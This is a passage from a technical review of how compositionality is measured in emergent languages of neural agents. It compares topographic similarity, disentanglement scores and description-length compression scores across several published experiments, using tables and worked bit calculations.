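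The training method also makes a higher compression score likely. Iterated learning favours languages that networks learn quickly, and prequential code length measures how quickly a network learns a language. The higher score is therefore partly a check that iterated learning worked as intended. The increase in topographic similarity is more informative, since that score doesn't involve a learner, but Ren and colleagues had already found it.

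### How much two conditions can show

Elmoznino and colleagues report averages for only two groups of languages, so even unrelated scores had an even chance of agreeing.

Individual scores for all ten languages would not settle the question either, because a high correlation between the two scores could come entirely from the difference between languages trained with and without iterated learning. If both scores put all five iterated-learning languages above all five ordinary ones but were unrelated within each group, their Spearman correlation over the ten languages would still average 0.76.

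If the ordinary languages all have a compression score of exactly 1, that score can't rank them. Their topographic similarity might still differ greatly.

A better test would use languages with many degrees of structure. Ren and colleagues produced such a range by varying how much training each agent received. Calculating prequential code length for those languages would show whether the two scores agree across the whole range, though the result would apply only to this type of game.

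### 384 bits and 3,200 pairs

The claim that a score of 1 means an arbitrary mapping depends on how the numerator is calculated. Elmoznino and colleagues set the numerator, K(Z), to 64 × log₂ 64 = 384 bits, which counts each object once. But the prequential data set used for the denominator contains every object 50 times, so the numerator and denominator, as described, don't count the same data. Listing all 3,200 entries in random order would take about 18,940 bits.

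The mismatch would be harmless under ideal conditions. Suppose the learner memorises every message it has seen and treats all 64 objects as equally likely meanings of a new one. If the code is arbitrary but consistent, each object takes 6 bits on its first appearance and none on the other 49. The total is 64 × 6 = 384 bits, so the ratio is 1, as Elmoznino and colleagues intend.

This works only if the learner retrains after every pair. With chunks of 50, the untrained network has to predict the first 50 objects, which takes about 300 bits for any language. Repeats within later chunks bring the total for the arbitrary code to about 550 bits. A perfect positional code still takes about 300 bits, but it would take only 32 with an ideal learner that retrained after every pair.

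| Numerator | Retraining | C^L(Z), arbitrary code | C^L(Z), positional code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 bits | After every pair | 1 | 12 |
| 384 bits | After every 50 pairs | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| 18,940 bits | After every pair | 49 | 599 |
| 18,940 bits | After every 50 pairs | 34 | 63 |

(These calculations include all 3,200 pairs. Setting some aside for validation would change the details but not the problem.)

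With the published numerator and chunk size, even a perfect language could score only about 1.28, and an arbitrary one would fall below the supposed minimum of 1. Elmoznino and colleagues may have rescaled the code length or capped it at 384 bits. A cap would be legitimate, because a program can always ignore the messages, and it would explain why the ordinary languages scored exactly 1. But any language whose code length exceeded the cap would then score 1, even if it had a lot of structure. The released code should show which calculation they used.

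If two objects share a message, the listener needs one more bit each time to tell them apart, which adds 100 bits per pair when each object has 50 messages. Even with an ideal learner, a positional code with four such pairs would need about 432 bits, more than the 384 for an arbitrary code without ambiguity. The positional code's topographic similarity would still be around 0.9. A compression score of 1 could therefore also mean that a regular language has a few ambiguous messages.

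None of this changes the order of the two conditions, because both have the same numerator, but it undermines the claim that the absolute values are meaningful. Topographic similarity also has a usable zero point in this game, since anyone can shuffle the messages and recalculate it. With Pearson's correlation and 64 objects, the average over shuffles would be 0 without self-pairs and 0.22 with them.

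### Training under a compression pressure

*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* builds several pressures towards simpler languages into the training itself. A speaker describes an image in a message of up to ten symbols, and a listener reconstructs the image. The method, CELEBI, makes three changes to the usual training:

- **Progressive decoding** makes the listener reconstruct the image after every symbol, which rewards messages that convey information early.
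- **Final-state imitation** trains each new speaker to produce the same final reconstruction as its predecessor, not the same message.
- **Pairwise distance maximisation** encourages new speakers to use messages that differ from one another.

The experiments used two data sets, Shapes3D (coloured three-dimensional shapes) and MPI3D (images of a robot arm), with ten random seeds. The paper reports topographic similarity and four measures of irregularity, including synonymy, which is high when one attribute value has several symbols, and entanglement, which is high when attributes share message positions. Each cell gives the Shapes3D result first and the MPI3D result second.

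| Training | Topographic similarity | Synonymy (lower is more regular) | Entanglement (lower is more regular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.244, 0.133 | 0.563, 0.595 | 0.831, 0.852 |
| Progressive decoding only | 0.270, 0.137 | 0.640, 0.484 | 0.786, 0.786 |
| Final-state imitation only | 0.283, 0.156 | 0.633, 0.324 | 0.842, 0.830 |
| All three changes | 0.292, 0.153 | 0.654, 0.347 | 0.780, 0.756 |

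The full method has higher topographic similarity than the baseline on both data sets, but the gains are small, and some of the gains from individual steps are not statistically significant. Progressive decoding, for example, raised the score significantly on Shapes3D (p = 0.02) but not on MPI3D (p = 0.44). Final-state imitation did significantly better than ordinary message imitation on MPI3D (p = 0.0007) but not on Shapes3D (p = 0.26).

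The other metrics agree with topographic similarity on MPI3D but not on Shapes3D. Calculated from the paper's published averages for all seven training variants, the Spearman correlation between topographic similarity and synonymy-based regularity is 0.88 on MPI3D but −0.95 on Shapes3D. For entanglement, the most similar of the four metrics to posdis, the correlations are 0.76 and 0.40. Seven variants are too few for precise estimates.

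The paper finds no clear trend in the four measures and argues that they define regularity too narrowly. They are based on the assumption that each attribute value occupies a single position, but a compositional code may spread it over several symbols. The objection is reasonable when messages have many more symbols than they need, but it doesn't explain why the correlation changes sign between data sets.

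DCI disentanglement (D) was significantly higher with the full method than in the baseline emergent language on both data sets, rising from 0.108 to 0.112 on Shapes3D and from 0.114 to 0.137 on MPI3D. Topographic similarity and D therefore agree on the direction of the change, although this comparison again covers only two conditions.

The paper doesn't estimate the description length of the learned languages, so it can't show whether a compression score would agree with topographic similarity or disentanglement metrics. It does measure how many symbols of a message the listener needs for a good reconstruction. On MPI3D, progressive decoding reduced this number from 9.3 to 6.6, but topographic similarity barely changed.

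Short messages and simple semantics can be conflicting goals. Shapes3D has six attributes with 10, 10, 10, 8, 4 and 15 possible values, or 480,000 combinations. With an alphabet of ten symbols, six symbols are enough to give every combination its own message. A code with a separate block for each attribute needs seven, because the attribute with 15 values takes two symbols. The paper proves more generally that minimising message length alone can rule out compositional codes. The conflict doesn't arise in the game that Elmoznino and colleagues used, because the shortest possible message there has two symbols, which is exactly enough for a positional code.

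## Entangled and context-dependent codes

Without iterated learning, agents often settle on codes in which no symbol stands for a single attribute. Some of these codes work almost perfectly for new combinations of attributes, even though they score poorly on topographic similarity, posdis and bosdis. A few hand-built codes have the same low scores but very short descriptions.

### Generalisation with low scores

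Chaabouni and colleagues used a reconstruction game. A sender sees an object with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and describes it in a short message. The receiver has to name every attribute value instead of picking the object from a list. The agents trained on 90% of the possible objects and were tested on the other 10% to see whether they could communicate about new combinations of attribute values.

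Accuracy on new combinations depended mostly on the number of possible objects, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86. The three scores, which agree only weakly with one another, seemed to matter much less. At least one of them correlated significantly with accuracy in only four of 141 settings. This is weaker evidence than it seems because most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 1% level.

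The ranges are more convincing. In a setting with two attributes of 100 values each, three-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 100, languages with over 98% accuracy on new combinations had posdis scores from 0.02 to 0.72, bosdis from 0.03 to 0.40 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64. But languages with a high posdis usually did generalise well. Across all settings, 90% of the languages with a posdis above 0.5 had more than 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for bosdis and 11% for topographic similarity.

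Chaabouni and colleagues analysed two languages from this setting that both generalised to over 99% of new objects. The first has a posdis of 0.70. Its third symbol carries 6.4 of the 6.6 bits that identify the first attribute, and its second symbol carries 6.0 bits about the second attribute (figures converted to bits). Neither position uses all 100 symbols, so some symbols are ambiguous, and the first symbol helps to resolve the ambiguity.

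The second language has a posdis of 0.05. Each of its symbols carries between 2.5 and 3.1 bits about each attribute. When the researchers shuffled the symbols in any one position across messages, the receiver named both attributes correctly at most 8% of the time. The code is still far from random, since each symbol in a random codebook of this size would carry a little under 1 bit about each attribute. Posdis doesn't reflect this difference because it subtracts the information about one attribute from the information about the other, and the two amounts are nearly equal.

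### What generalisation says about description length

A test on 10% of the objects puts only a loose limit on description length. Listing the 10,000 objects in arbitrary order takes 118,458 bits. Suppose that a code seemed arbitrary to a learner for the first 9,000 objects, and that the learner then predicted the rest with 99% accuracy. Its prequential code length would still be about 110,100 bits, for a compression score of 1.08. A perfect positional code would need 1,050 bits and score 113. A language that passes the test could be anywhere between the two. (These figures, and the other bit counts in this section, follow from the definitions and are not published results.)

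A further experiment suggests that the emergent codes are far from the positional code. Chaabouni and colleagues kept the number of training objects at 9,000 but raised the number of values per attribute from 100 to 140 and then 200. Accuracy on new combinations fell from 92.7% to 66.7% and then 22.8%. With 200 values, each value still appeared about 45 times in training. A learner that knew the code was positional would need to see each value only once, which takes about 1,300 random messages. The sender may cause some of the failures, since it has to produce messages for objects it has never described.

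In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) argue that a random 10% is too easy a test. They repeated the setting with 100 values but let one value, 0, appear in only three training objects: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The other 196 objects containing a 0 formed a stricter test. They trained 20 pairs of agents with the original networks and 20 with networks that use a modified attention mechanism.

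| Average over 20 runs | Original networks | Attention networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, new combinations of familiar values | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy, new combinations with the rare value | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Posdis | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Bosdis | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.53 | 0.83 |

No run with low posdis or low topographic similarity did well on the stricter test, but many runs with high scores on these metrics failed it. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary for good generalisation but not sufficient, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

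The stricter test is also closer to what description length rewards, because in a positional code one example per position is enough to establish what 0 looks like. But the comparison mixes the effect of the code with the effect of the network. When Auersperger and Pecina taught the original type of receiver a perfectly regular code they had written themselves, it still scored only 44% on the stricter test. The claim of necessity therefore depends mostly on 20 runs of one architecture, which was chosen because it favours regular codes.

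### How quickly new receivers learn

Chaabouni and colleagues' experiment with frozen senders and new receivers reflects description length more directly. They measured how quickly the new receivers learned and how accurately they understood messages about new combinations. The table gives Spearman correlations in the order posdis, bosdis, topographic similarity.

| New receiver | Learning speed | Accuracy on new combinations |
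|---|---|---|
| Same as the original (recurrent, 500 units) | 0.87, 0.85, 0.87 | 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 |
| Smaller (recurrent, 50 units) | 0.71, 0.68, 0.71 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.54 |
| Feed-forward, 500 units | 0.35, 0.33, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.51, 0.48 |

Simple semantics should improve both learning speed and prequential code length, but only prequential code length measures how well a learner predicts items it hasn't yet seen. A network that memorises an arbitrary codebook in a few dozen passes scores fairly well on learning speed, but it still needs nearly the full number of bits for each new object.

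The right-hand column is more closely related to description length, because accuracy on new combinations after 9,000 training objects is one point near the end of the prequential curve, measured in correct answers instead of bits. The correlations in this column are positive for all three receivers, so description length would probably agree at least roughly with posdis and bosdis on this set of languages.

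The agreement weakens as messages get longer. Chaabouni and colleagues found no significant correlation between posdis and learning speed for any of the three receivers when messages had twelve symbols drawn from a vocabulary of 50.

Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023), in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*, found much the same in a larger game, with six attributes of ten values each and ten-symbol messages. They trained new agents to copy 30 emergent languages. For receivers that learned by direct supervision, learning speed correlated at 0.75 with topographic similarity and 0.81 with bosdis, but only 0.17 with posdis. The original agents' accuracy on new combinations correlated at about 0.8 with topographic similarity and 0.29 with posdis. These agents had trained on only 5,315 of a million objects, which makes the test much harder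 than holding out 10%.

### Languages written by hand

Emergent languages differ in many ways at once. Kharitonov and Baroni's *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* avoids this by replacing the sender with a fixed rule. Each object has two attributes, each with 31 possible values. The two languages are the positional code and the modular code, whose symbols are the sum and difference of the attribute values.

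They gave the receiver three different tasks. It had to output the two attribute values, the sum and difference themselves, or two other linear combinations of the values (all modulo 31). A fifth of the 961 objects served as the test set. These are the averages over 20 runs for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network:

| Required output | Language | Passes to learn the training set | Accuracy on new objects |
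|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute values | Positional | 5.3 | 0.97 |
| Attribute values | Modular | 20.1 | 0.08 |
| Sum and difference | Positional | 20.1 | 0.06 |
| Sum and difference | Modular | 5.5 | 0.97 |
| Other linear combinations | Positional | 30.0 | 0.00 |
| Other linear combinations | Modular | 26.6 | 0.00 |

The easier language is whichever one has symbols that match the required output. If the output matches neither language, the receiver memorises both without generalising. Posdis against the original attributes is 1 for the positional code and 0 for the modular code in every row. If posdis were computed against the required outputs instead, it would match the learning results in the first four rows. A low posdis therefore depends on the chosen attributes as well as the code. A compression score also depends on both, since Z has to be whatever the receiver is supposed to recover.

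The first two rows also show that code length can differ much more than learning speed. The modular code takes about four times as many passes to learn as the positional one. If the receiver's probabilities match its accuracy, encoding a new object takes about 9.5 bits with the modular code and 0.5 bits with the positional one, a ratio of nearly 20. Without any message, it would take 9.9 bits. The modular figure would be lower if the receiver often got one attribute right, which it might. A formula with four coefficients would decode every modular message, but the network doesn't learn it.

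In a second experiment, the objects were points in a circle. In one language, the two symbols gave a point's coordinates on a 100 by 100 grid. The other language first rotated the plane by 45 degrees. If we divide the original coordinates into the same 100 steps, the rotation lowers posdis from 0.97 to 0. Yet the receiver learned both languages at nearly the same rate and did about equally well on new points. Kharitonov and Baroni point out that the linear output layer of a typical network can learn any rotation equally easily.

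### Symbols whose meaning depends on context

In many phrases of natural language, what one word contributes depends on the others. A blue circle is both blue and a circle, but a good cook isn't simply a good person who cooks. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi's *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* calls compositionality trivial when the meaning of the whole is the intersection of the meanings of the parts, as in "blue circle", and non-trivial when the parts combine in a more complex way.

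They built nine codes, mostly for objects with 25 colours and 25 shapes. One is trivially compositional and two are arbitrary. The other six are non-trivial:

- **Order-sensitive:** a symbol means a colour in the first position and a shape in the second.
- **Negation:** there are only two shapes, and the code expresses "circle" as "not box".
- **Context-sensitive:** the sender names the colour, the shape or both, depending on what the situation requires.
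- **Entangled:** this is the modular code.
- **Rotated:** the symbols are the sum and difference without remainders.
- **Diagonal:** one symbol gives a total and the other says how to split it.

They tested topographic similarity, posdis, bosdis and four other measures. Context independence measures how reliably a symbol and an attribute value occur together. Conflict count is the number of exceptions to a dictionary that pairs each symbol with one value. Generalisation is a new receiver's accuracy on unseen objects. The fourth measure, tree reconstruction error (described earlier), here used a simple function to combine the learned vectors.

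Almost all the measures gave the trivial code a good score and the arbitrary codes a bad one. Topographic similarity, posdis, bosdis, context independence and conflict count detected only the simplest non-trivial codes, such as negation and order-sensitivity. Only tree reconstruction error gave all six non-trivial codes a good score. Generalisation was low for all the non-trivial codes except the order-sensitive one, and Korbak and colleagues suggest that these low scores may reflect the receiver's limited capacity.

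### The diagonal code, entry by entry

The diagonal code illustrates what the low scores do not capture. It encodes colour c and shape s, each numbered from 0 to 24, as two symbols. The first symbol is c + s, and the second is the smaller of s and 24 − c. An object with c = 3 and s = 5 becomes (8, 5), and one with c = 20 and s = 10 becomes (30, 4).

To decode a message, the receiver looks at the first symbol. If it is 24 or less, the second symbol is the shape, and the receiver subtracts it from the first to get the colour. If it is more than 24, the receiver subtracts the second symbol from 24 to get the colour, then subtracts the colour from the first symbol to get the shape. The second symbol therefore refers directly to a shape in one context and to a colour in the other.

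The decoder needs the two-case rule and three tables, one each to number the 49 symbols, the 25 colours and the 25 shapes.

| Code | Table entries | Rules | Bits for the tables | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 50 | none | 167 | 29 |
| Diagonal | 99 | one, with two cases | 376 | 10 to 13 |
| Random codebook | 625 | none | 4,909 | 1 |

The lower score for the diagonal code includes 100 bits for the rule, which is probably more than the rule needs. The diagonal code's description length is much closer to the positional code's than to the random codebook's.

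The diagonal code has a posdis of exactly 0 because each symbol is equally informative about colour and shape. This holds for the first symbol because it is a sum, and for the second because the two cases of the rule mirror each other. The diagonal code therefore ranks last on posdis, slightly below the random codebook.

Topographic similarity detects the code's structure better than the published comparison implies. Of the 195,000 pairs of objects, 15,000 differ in only one attribute, and 15,000 pairs of messages differ in only one symbol. 5,200 pairs are in both sets, whereas a random codebook would average 1,154. The correlation is (5,200 − 1,154) / (15,000 − 1,154), or 0.29. That is low next to the positional code's 1, but the scores of shuffled codes have a standard deviation of only about 0.002, so the structure would be easy to detect by comparing the score with theirs.

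Tree reconstruction error can be perfect for this code even if the combining function is plain addition. For each position, the colour and the shape each give every possible symbol a number of points, and the symbol with the highest total is chosen. For the first position, let colour c give 2kc − k² points to symbol k, and let shape s give it 2ks, so that the total is highest when k = c + s. For the second position, symbol k starts with k points and receives a large penalty from the colour if k is above 24 − c, and from the shape if k is above s. The chosen symbol is the largest one without a penalty, which is the smaller of 24 − c and s.

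But this measure doesn't count the size of the table. With 49 symbols and two positions, it learns 98 numbers for each of 50 attribute values, or 4,900 in all, to reproduce 625 messages. When Korbak and colleagues replaced the simple combining function with a small neural network, even the arbitrary codes got a low error. The measure works only if someone restricts the combining function in advance, whereas description length would count the bits needed to specify that function.

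Compression scores have trouble with the context-sensitive code instead. If every colour and shape occurs in each of three contexts, there are 1,875 cases, which take 17,688 bits to list. A dictionary of 50 words takes 214 bits, which alone would give a compression score of 83. However, the one-word messages leave out an attribute, and filling in the missing values takes another 4,184 bits, so the score is only 4, even though the sender left that information out on purpose. The score would be higher if Z contained only what the context required. Tree reconstruction error avoids the problem because it is based on predicting messages from meanings, so it does not penalize omitted details.

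### Two readings of a low posdis

If a code has a short description but a posdis near 0, posdis could be missing real structure. The usual definition of compositionality doesn't require each part to carry one attribute. Someone who knows the 99 entries and one rule of the diagonal code can read all 625 messages, which is what a compositional code is for. The experimenter also chooses the attributes, and Kharitonov and Baroni reversed one code's advantage over another by changing the required output. On this view, context-dependence is a matter of degree. Elmoznino and colleagues treat perfect disentanglement as an extreme case of compositionality and allow for intermediate cases where words interact or depend slightly on context. Posdis gives many of these intermediate cases the same score as noise.

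The other conclusion is that the compression score increases with regularity of any kind, including kinds that have nothing to do with parts. Suppose each whole message in a positional code for 10,000 objects is encrypted with a secret key. The semantics are still short, and even if the cipher and key took 10,000 bits to describe, the compression score would be almost 11. Yet no symbol means anything on its own, similar objects have unrelated messages, and no practical learner could interpret a new message after seeing thousands of old ones. This language shouldn't be called compositional, and posdis rightly gives it a score near 0.

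Defenders of posdis can also answer the charge that attributes are arbitrary. Auersperger and Pecina argue that the factors behind our experience recur in many situations and matter for many tasks, which is why languages have a word for water but not one for water when the wind is blowing. A receiver that needs only an object's colour can read it from one symbol of a positional code, but has to calculate it from both symbols of the diagonal code.

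The first reading seems right for the diagonal code and the rotated coordinates, and the second for the cipher. The modular code is harder to classify, since its formula is short but the networks that Kharitonov and Baroni trained hardly generalised from it. Much of the dispute concerns the ideal description length, which is the length of the shortest program, whether or not anyone could find it. Prequential code length would separate the clear cases, because a network learns the rotated coordinates as easily as the original ones, while the encrypted messages would take nearly as many bits to encode as those from a random codebook.

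Nobody knows the shortest program for an emergent language, so the best available evidence is how new learners behave. In Chaabouni and colleagues' games with short messages, new receivers generally learned low-posdis languages more slowly and generalised from them less well. Any structure that posdis missed in those languages was hard for other networks to use. In the longer messages that Cheng and colleagues studied, posdis was only weakly related to learning speed, so a low value would be a poor reason to call a language unstructured.

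## Synonyms, homonyms and multi-symbol morphemes

Natural languages, like ciphers and modular arithmetic, break the rule of one symbol for each attribute value. English has synonyms such as "bike" and "bicycle", ambiguous words such as "bank", and forms such as "went", which fuses an action with a tense. These features lower topographic similarity or the disentanglement scores, yet English speakers understand sentences they have never heard.

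### Regularity and compositionality

In a chapter of *Information Structure in Mappings* first published with Kenny Smith, Conklin (2025) argues that topographic similarity and posdis measure how regular a language is, not whether it is compositional. Neural agents can communicate about thousands of meanings they never saw in training, which an arbitrary code wouldn't allow. Conklin concludes that their languages are compositional, but with a lot of variation.

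The argument depends on treating generalisation as proof of compositionality. Chaabouni and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from similar results, so the disagreement is partly about what "compositionality" means.

To describe the variation, Conklin calculates how often each symbol appears in each position for each attribute value, and derives four measures from these frequencies. Each measure runs from 0 (regular) to 1. Synonymy (several symbols for one value) and entanglement (attributes sharing positions) mean the same as in the CELEBI results. Homonymy is high when one symbol can stand for many values, and word-order freedom is high when an attribute has no fixed position.

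Synonymy and freedom both use the entropy of the symbol s_p in position p, given a value v, divided by the logarithm of the number of symbols, n. For one attribute,

$$\text{synonymy} = \operatorname*{mean}_{v}\,\min_{p}\frac{H(s_p\mid v)}{\log n},\qquad \text{freedom} = \min_{p}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{v}\frac{H(s_p\mid v)}{\log n}$$

Conklin tested agents on 15,625 simple sentences, each with a subject, a verb and an object, with 25 options for each part. Messages had up to six symbols from an alphabet of 26. He trained networks of three sizes 20 times each and tested them on ordinary held-out sentences and on a harder set chosen to combine words in unfamiliar ways.

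| Language | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, harder test | Synonymy | Homonymy | Freedom | Entanglement | Topographic similarity | Posdis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly regular | – | – | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Random | – | – | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small networks | 98% | 73% | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Medium networks | 98% | 82% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
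| Large networks | 98% | 81% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Larger networks developed more varied languages, but network size had no significant correlation with accuracy on the harder test. Regularity predicted accuracy early in training, and the relationship faded as the languages improved. Conklin attributes this to languages needing some regularity to generalise, but not the maximum. None of the languages came close to full regularity, so the experiment can't show whether regularity near the maximum affects generalisation.

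The regular language's topographic similarity of 0.62 is surprisingly low, since Conklin describes such languages as scoring close to 1. The choice of distances probably explains the difference. The small networks' languages reach 34% of the regular language's score, and the large networks' languages reach 23%.

Conklin also discusses residual entropy, which measures how uncertain an attribute remains after someone reads the positions assigned to it. The regular language minimises residual entropy. Under this measure, as under posdis, some kinds of ordinary variation count as evidence against compositionality.

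The four measures overlap. Synonymy is an average of minimums and freedom is the minimum of the averages, so freedom is never lower than synonymy, and the two are equal whenever one position is best for every value. In the free-order code for 49 meanings, synonymy and freedom are both 0.63, even though every value has exactly one word. In a positional code with two synonyms for every value, both are 0.26, although the word order is fixed. This overlap helps explain why synonymy, freedom and entanglement had almost identical correlations with network size (0.67 to 0.69).

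These measures also cannot distinguish variation from arbitrariness. The modular code scores 1 on all four, about the same as a random code with many meanings. Conklin uses generalisation to distinguish them, and description length could do so too.

### What variation costs in bits

Synonyms and homonyms affect the compression score C^L(Z) very differently. In the earlier example of 1,000 random draws from the 49 meanings, K(Z) is about 5,615 bits. The figures here follow from the definitions.

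A positional code's two tables take 24.6 bits. Adding a synonym to one table means that eight symbols share seven values, which adds log₂ 28, or 4.8 bits, and lowers the score from 228 to 191. If every value has two synonymous symbols, the tables take 58.7 bits and the score is 96. This doubles the number of dictionary entries, but a receiver who knows the dictionary can still decode every message unambiguously.

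Homonyms require extra bits each time an ambiguous message occurs, as shared messages do in the object reference game. If two values of the first attribute share a symbol, 2/7 of the messages are ambiguous and each needs an extra bit. This adds about 286 bits for 1,000 messages, while the table grows by only 1.6 bits.

| Code | Topographic similarity | Posdis | MIG | Bits for Z given the messages | C^L(Z) |
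|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 228 |
| Two synonyms for every value | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1 | 59 | 96 |
| One homonym | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 | 312 | 18 |
| Random codebook (average) | 0 | about 0.05 | about 0.05 | 209 | 27 |

(Topographic similarity uses Pearson's correlation over pairs of different meanings.)

Topographic similarity ranks the code with one homonym above the code full of synonyms. C^L(Z) reverses that order and even ranks the homonym code below the random codebook, which is arbitrary but unambiguous. More data widens the gap in C^L(Z) between the synonym and homonym codes. With 100,000 draws, the synonym code scores about 9,600, and the homonym code still scores about 20.

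The disentanglement scores disagree because they divide by different entropies. Posdis divides by the entropy of the symbol, so synonyms lower it but homonyms don't. The reverse is true of the MIG, which divides by the entropy of the attribute. Like the MIG, residual entropy penalizes the homonym but not the synonyms here, at 0.05 for the code with one homonym and 0 for the code with synonyms.

Conklin remarks that homonyms make a language more compressible because it needs fewer forms. They do shorten the encoding of the messages by 286 bits, but corrections add those bits back. Synonyms lengthen the encoding of the messages, since each arbitrary choice between two synonyms adds a bit. C(Z) would therefore favor languages without meaningless synonyms.

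A homonym lowers the score much less when context makes its meaning clear. "Bank", for example, rarely causes confusion because its meanings seldom fit the same sentence. Suppose that in the positional code, the two values sharing a symbol never occur with the same value of the second attribute. The second symbol then determines the meaning, and the receiver needs at most 7 bits to record which reading goes with each of the second symbol's seven values. Only 42 meanings can occur, so K(Z) is about 5,392 bits, and the homonym lowers the score from 219 to 162.

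In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had pairs of people, pairs of language models and mixed pairs develop labels for 27 pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. They report synonymy, homonymy and word-order freedom because topographic similarity alone can miss structure in a varied language. The languages adapted to language models had less variation than those adapted to humans, but were more degenerate, meaning that more pictures shared a label. Less variation should shorten the dictionary, but shared labels require extra bits to identify the right picture, so the compression score could favour either group.

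### Morphemes longer than one symbol

Posdis, bosdis and Conklin's measures all treat symbols one at a time. In most human languages, single sounds or letters mean nothing, and morphemes such as "play" and "-ed" usually combine several of them. Linguists call this double articulation.

Multi-symbol morphemes have little effect on description length. Suppose 4,096 objects have three attributes with 16 values each, and every value has its own block of three characters from an alphabet of eight. Spelling out the 48 blocks takes at most 432 bits, while listing every object once takes 43,250 bits, so the compression score is about 100. However, bosdis is low, as it was for the three-symbol blocks that the frozen language models used.

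In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) measured bosdis before and after grouping characters into larger segments. One of their methods, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbouring units into one. Another places a boundary wherever the next character becomes harder to predict. If bosdis is higher for the segments than for the characters, the segments should be closer to real morphemes.

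The first tests of the methods used artificial languages. A concatenative language keeps the characters of each morpheme together, as in "played". A nonconcatenative language interleaves them, roughly as "sang" puts a past-tense vowel inside "s_ng". The fusion language has symbols for combinations of values. The last column of the table gives the number of training passes a new listener needed to exceed 99% accuracy.

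| Artificial language | Bosdis of characters | Bosdis of segments ÷ bosdis of characters | Topographic similarity | Passes to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenative | 0.076 | 7.8 | 0.63 | 4.9 |
| Partly concatenative | 0.076 | 1.8 | 0.62 | 3.9 |
| Nonconcatenative | 0.076 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 4.9 |
| Fusion | 0.126 | 4.5 | 0.24 | 29 |
| Random | 0.001 | 8.3 | 0.00 | over 100 |

Before segmentation, bosdis ranks the fusion language highest, although that language has much lower topographic similarity than the concatenative languages and takes six times as long to learn. Description length should agree with topographic similarity and learning time here, because the fusion language needs a table of attribute combinations, which has more entries than separate tables for each attribute.

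Segmentation helps only if each morpheme is an unbroken string of symbols. The nonconcatenative language is as easy to learn as the concatenative one, but its bosdis falls after segmentation. Gilberti and colleagues found the same pattern in natural languages, using 50 small sets of verb forms from Spanish and 50 from Arabic. Byte-pair encoding raised bosdis in 74% of the Spanish sets but in none of the Arabic ones, where roots and vowel patterns interleave.

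The ratio is also a poor test of whether a language has any structure, because it is highest for the random language. Gilberti and colleagues attribute this to that language's near-zero starting value and advise against relying on the ratio's size. Multiplying the ratio by the original bosdis gives a more useful comparison. The result is roughly 0.6 for the concatenative language and roughly 0.01 for the random one.

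Topographic similarity can instead fall when it is computed on segments rather than characters. For a perfectly concatenative language, it fell from 0.61 to 0.36. With the correct boundaries, the score would be 1, because changing one attribute would always change one segment. So the drop must come from misplaced boundaries, which can make similar messages look different.

### Fused grammatical forms

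Gilberti and colleagues then trained agents to communicate in nine-character messages, using an alphabet of eight characters. In some settings, one attribute had 42 values, like a set of verb roots, and the others had only a few, like tense and person. They trained agents eight times in each setting, with and without a penalty for placing certain characters next to each other, which imitated sounds that are hard to pronounce together.

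They found that the languages tended to fuse small attributes with each other rather than with the root. To detect fusion, they treated two attributes as one and checked which pair gave the highest topographic similarity. The attributes had 42, 2 and 3 values, and pairing the two smaller ones gave the highest score in six of eight languages. If all three pairs were equally likely, this would happen in six or more of the eight languages about 2% of the time.

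Description length could explain this. Separate tables for the three attributes take 173.5 bits. Fusing the two-valued and three-valued attributes replaces five entries with six and adds about 6 bits. Fusing the root with the two-valued attribute would add about 249 bits, and fusing it with the three-valued one would add about 530. Gilberti and colleagues suggest a similar explanation based on the number of symbols required. Human languages also fuse grammatical features with each other far more often than with a root, as "went" fuses "go" with the past tense.

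Across the eight combinations of setting and penalty, the published averages for topographic similarity and character-level bosdis have a Spearman correlation of −0.79. Attribute sizes explain part of this disagreement. With 42 roots and six grammatical combinations, each root appears in only six meanings, so symbol counts match roots by chance. Random messages would have a bosdis of roughly 0.2 there, compared with almost 0 for three attributes of 16 values. Comparing bosdis between games therefore requires a random baseline for each game.

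### Inducing a dictionary

The algorithm in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* uses both messages and meanings to find morphemes:

1. Count how often every sequence of symbols occurs with every combination of attribute values.
2. Select the pair of form and meaning with the highest mutual information.
3. Remove that pair wherever it occurs in the data.
4. Repeat with whatever remains.

On artificial languages with known morphemes, the method recovered complete pairs of form and meaning much better than two methods from machine translation. Most of its errors added or dropped a symbol or an attribute value. It did worst with small data sets, overlapping forms and non-compositional mappings.

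The paper then applied it to five emergent languages, two from games in which agents saw lists of attribute values and three from games with images of shapes. Meaning size is the average number of attribute values per morpheme. Synonymy is the entropy of the forms for a given meaning, and polysemy is the entropy of the meanings for a given form, both in bits.

| Game | Morphemes found | Symbols per form | Meaning size | Synonymy | Polysemy | Topographic similarity |
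|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four attributes, four values each | 223 | 3.07 | 1.37 | 1.52 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Eight yes-or-no attributes | 156 | 2.08 | 1.55 | 1.91 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
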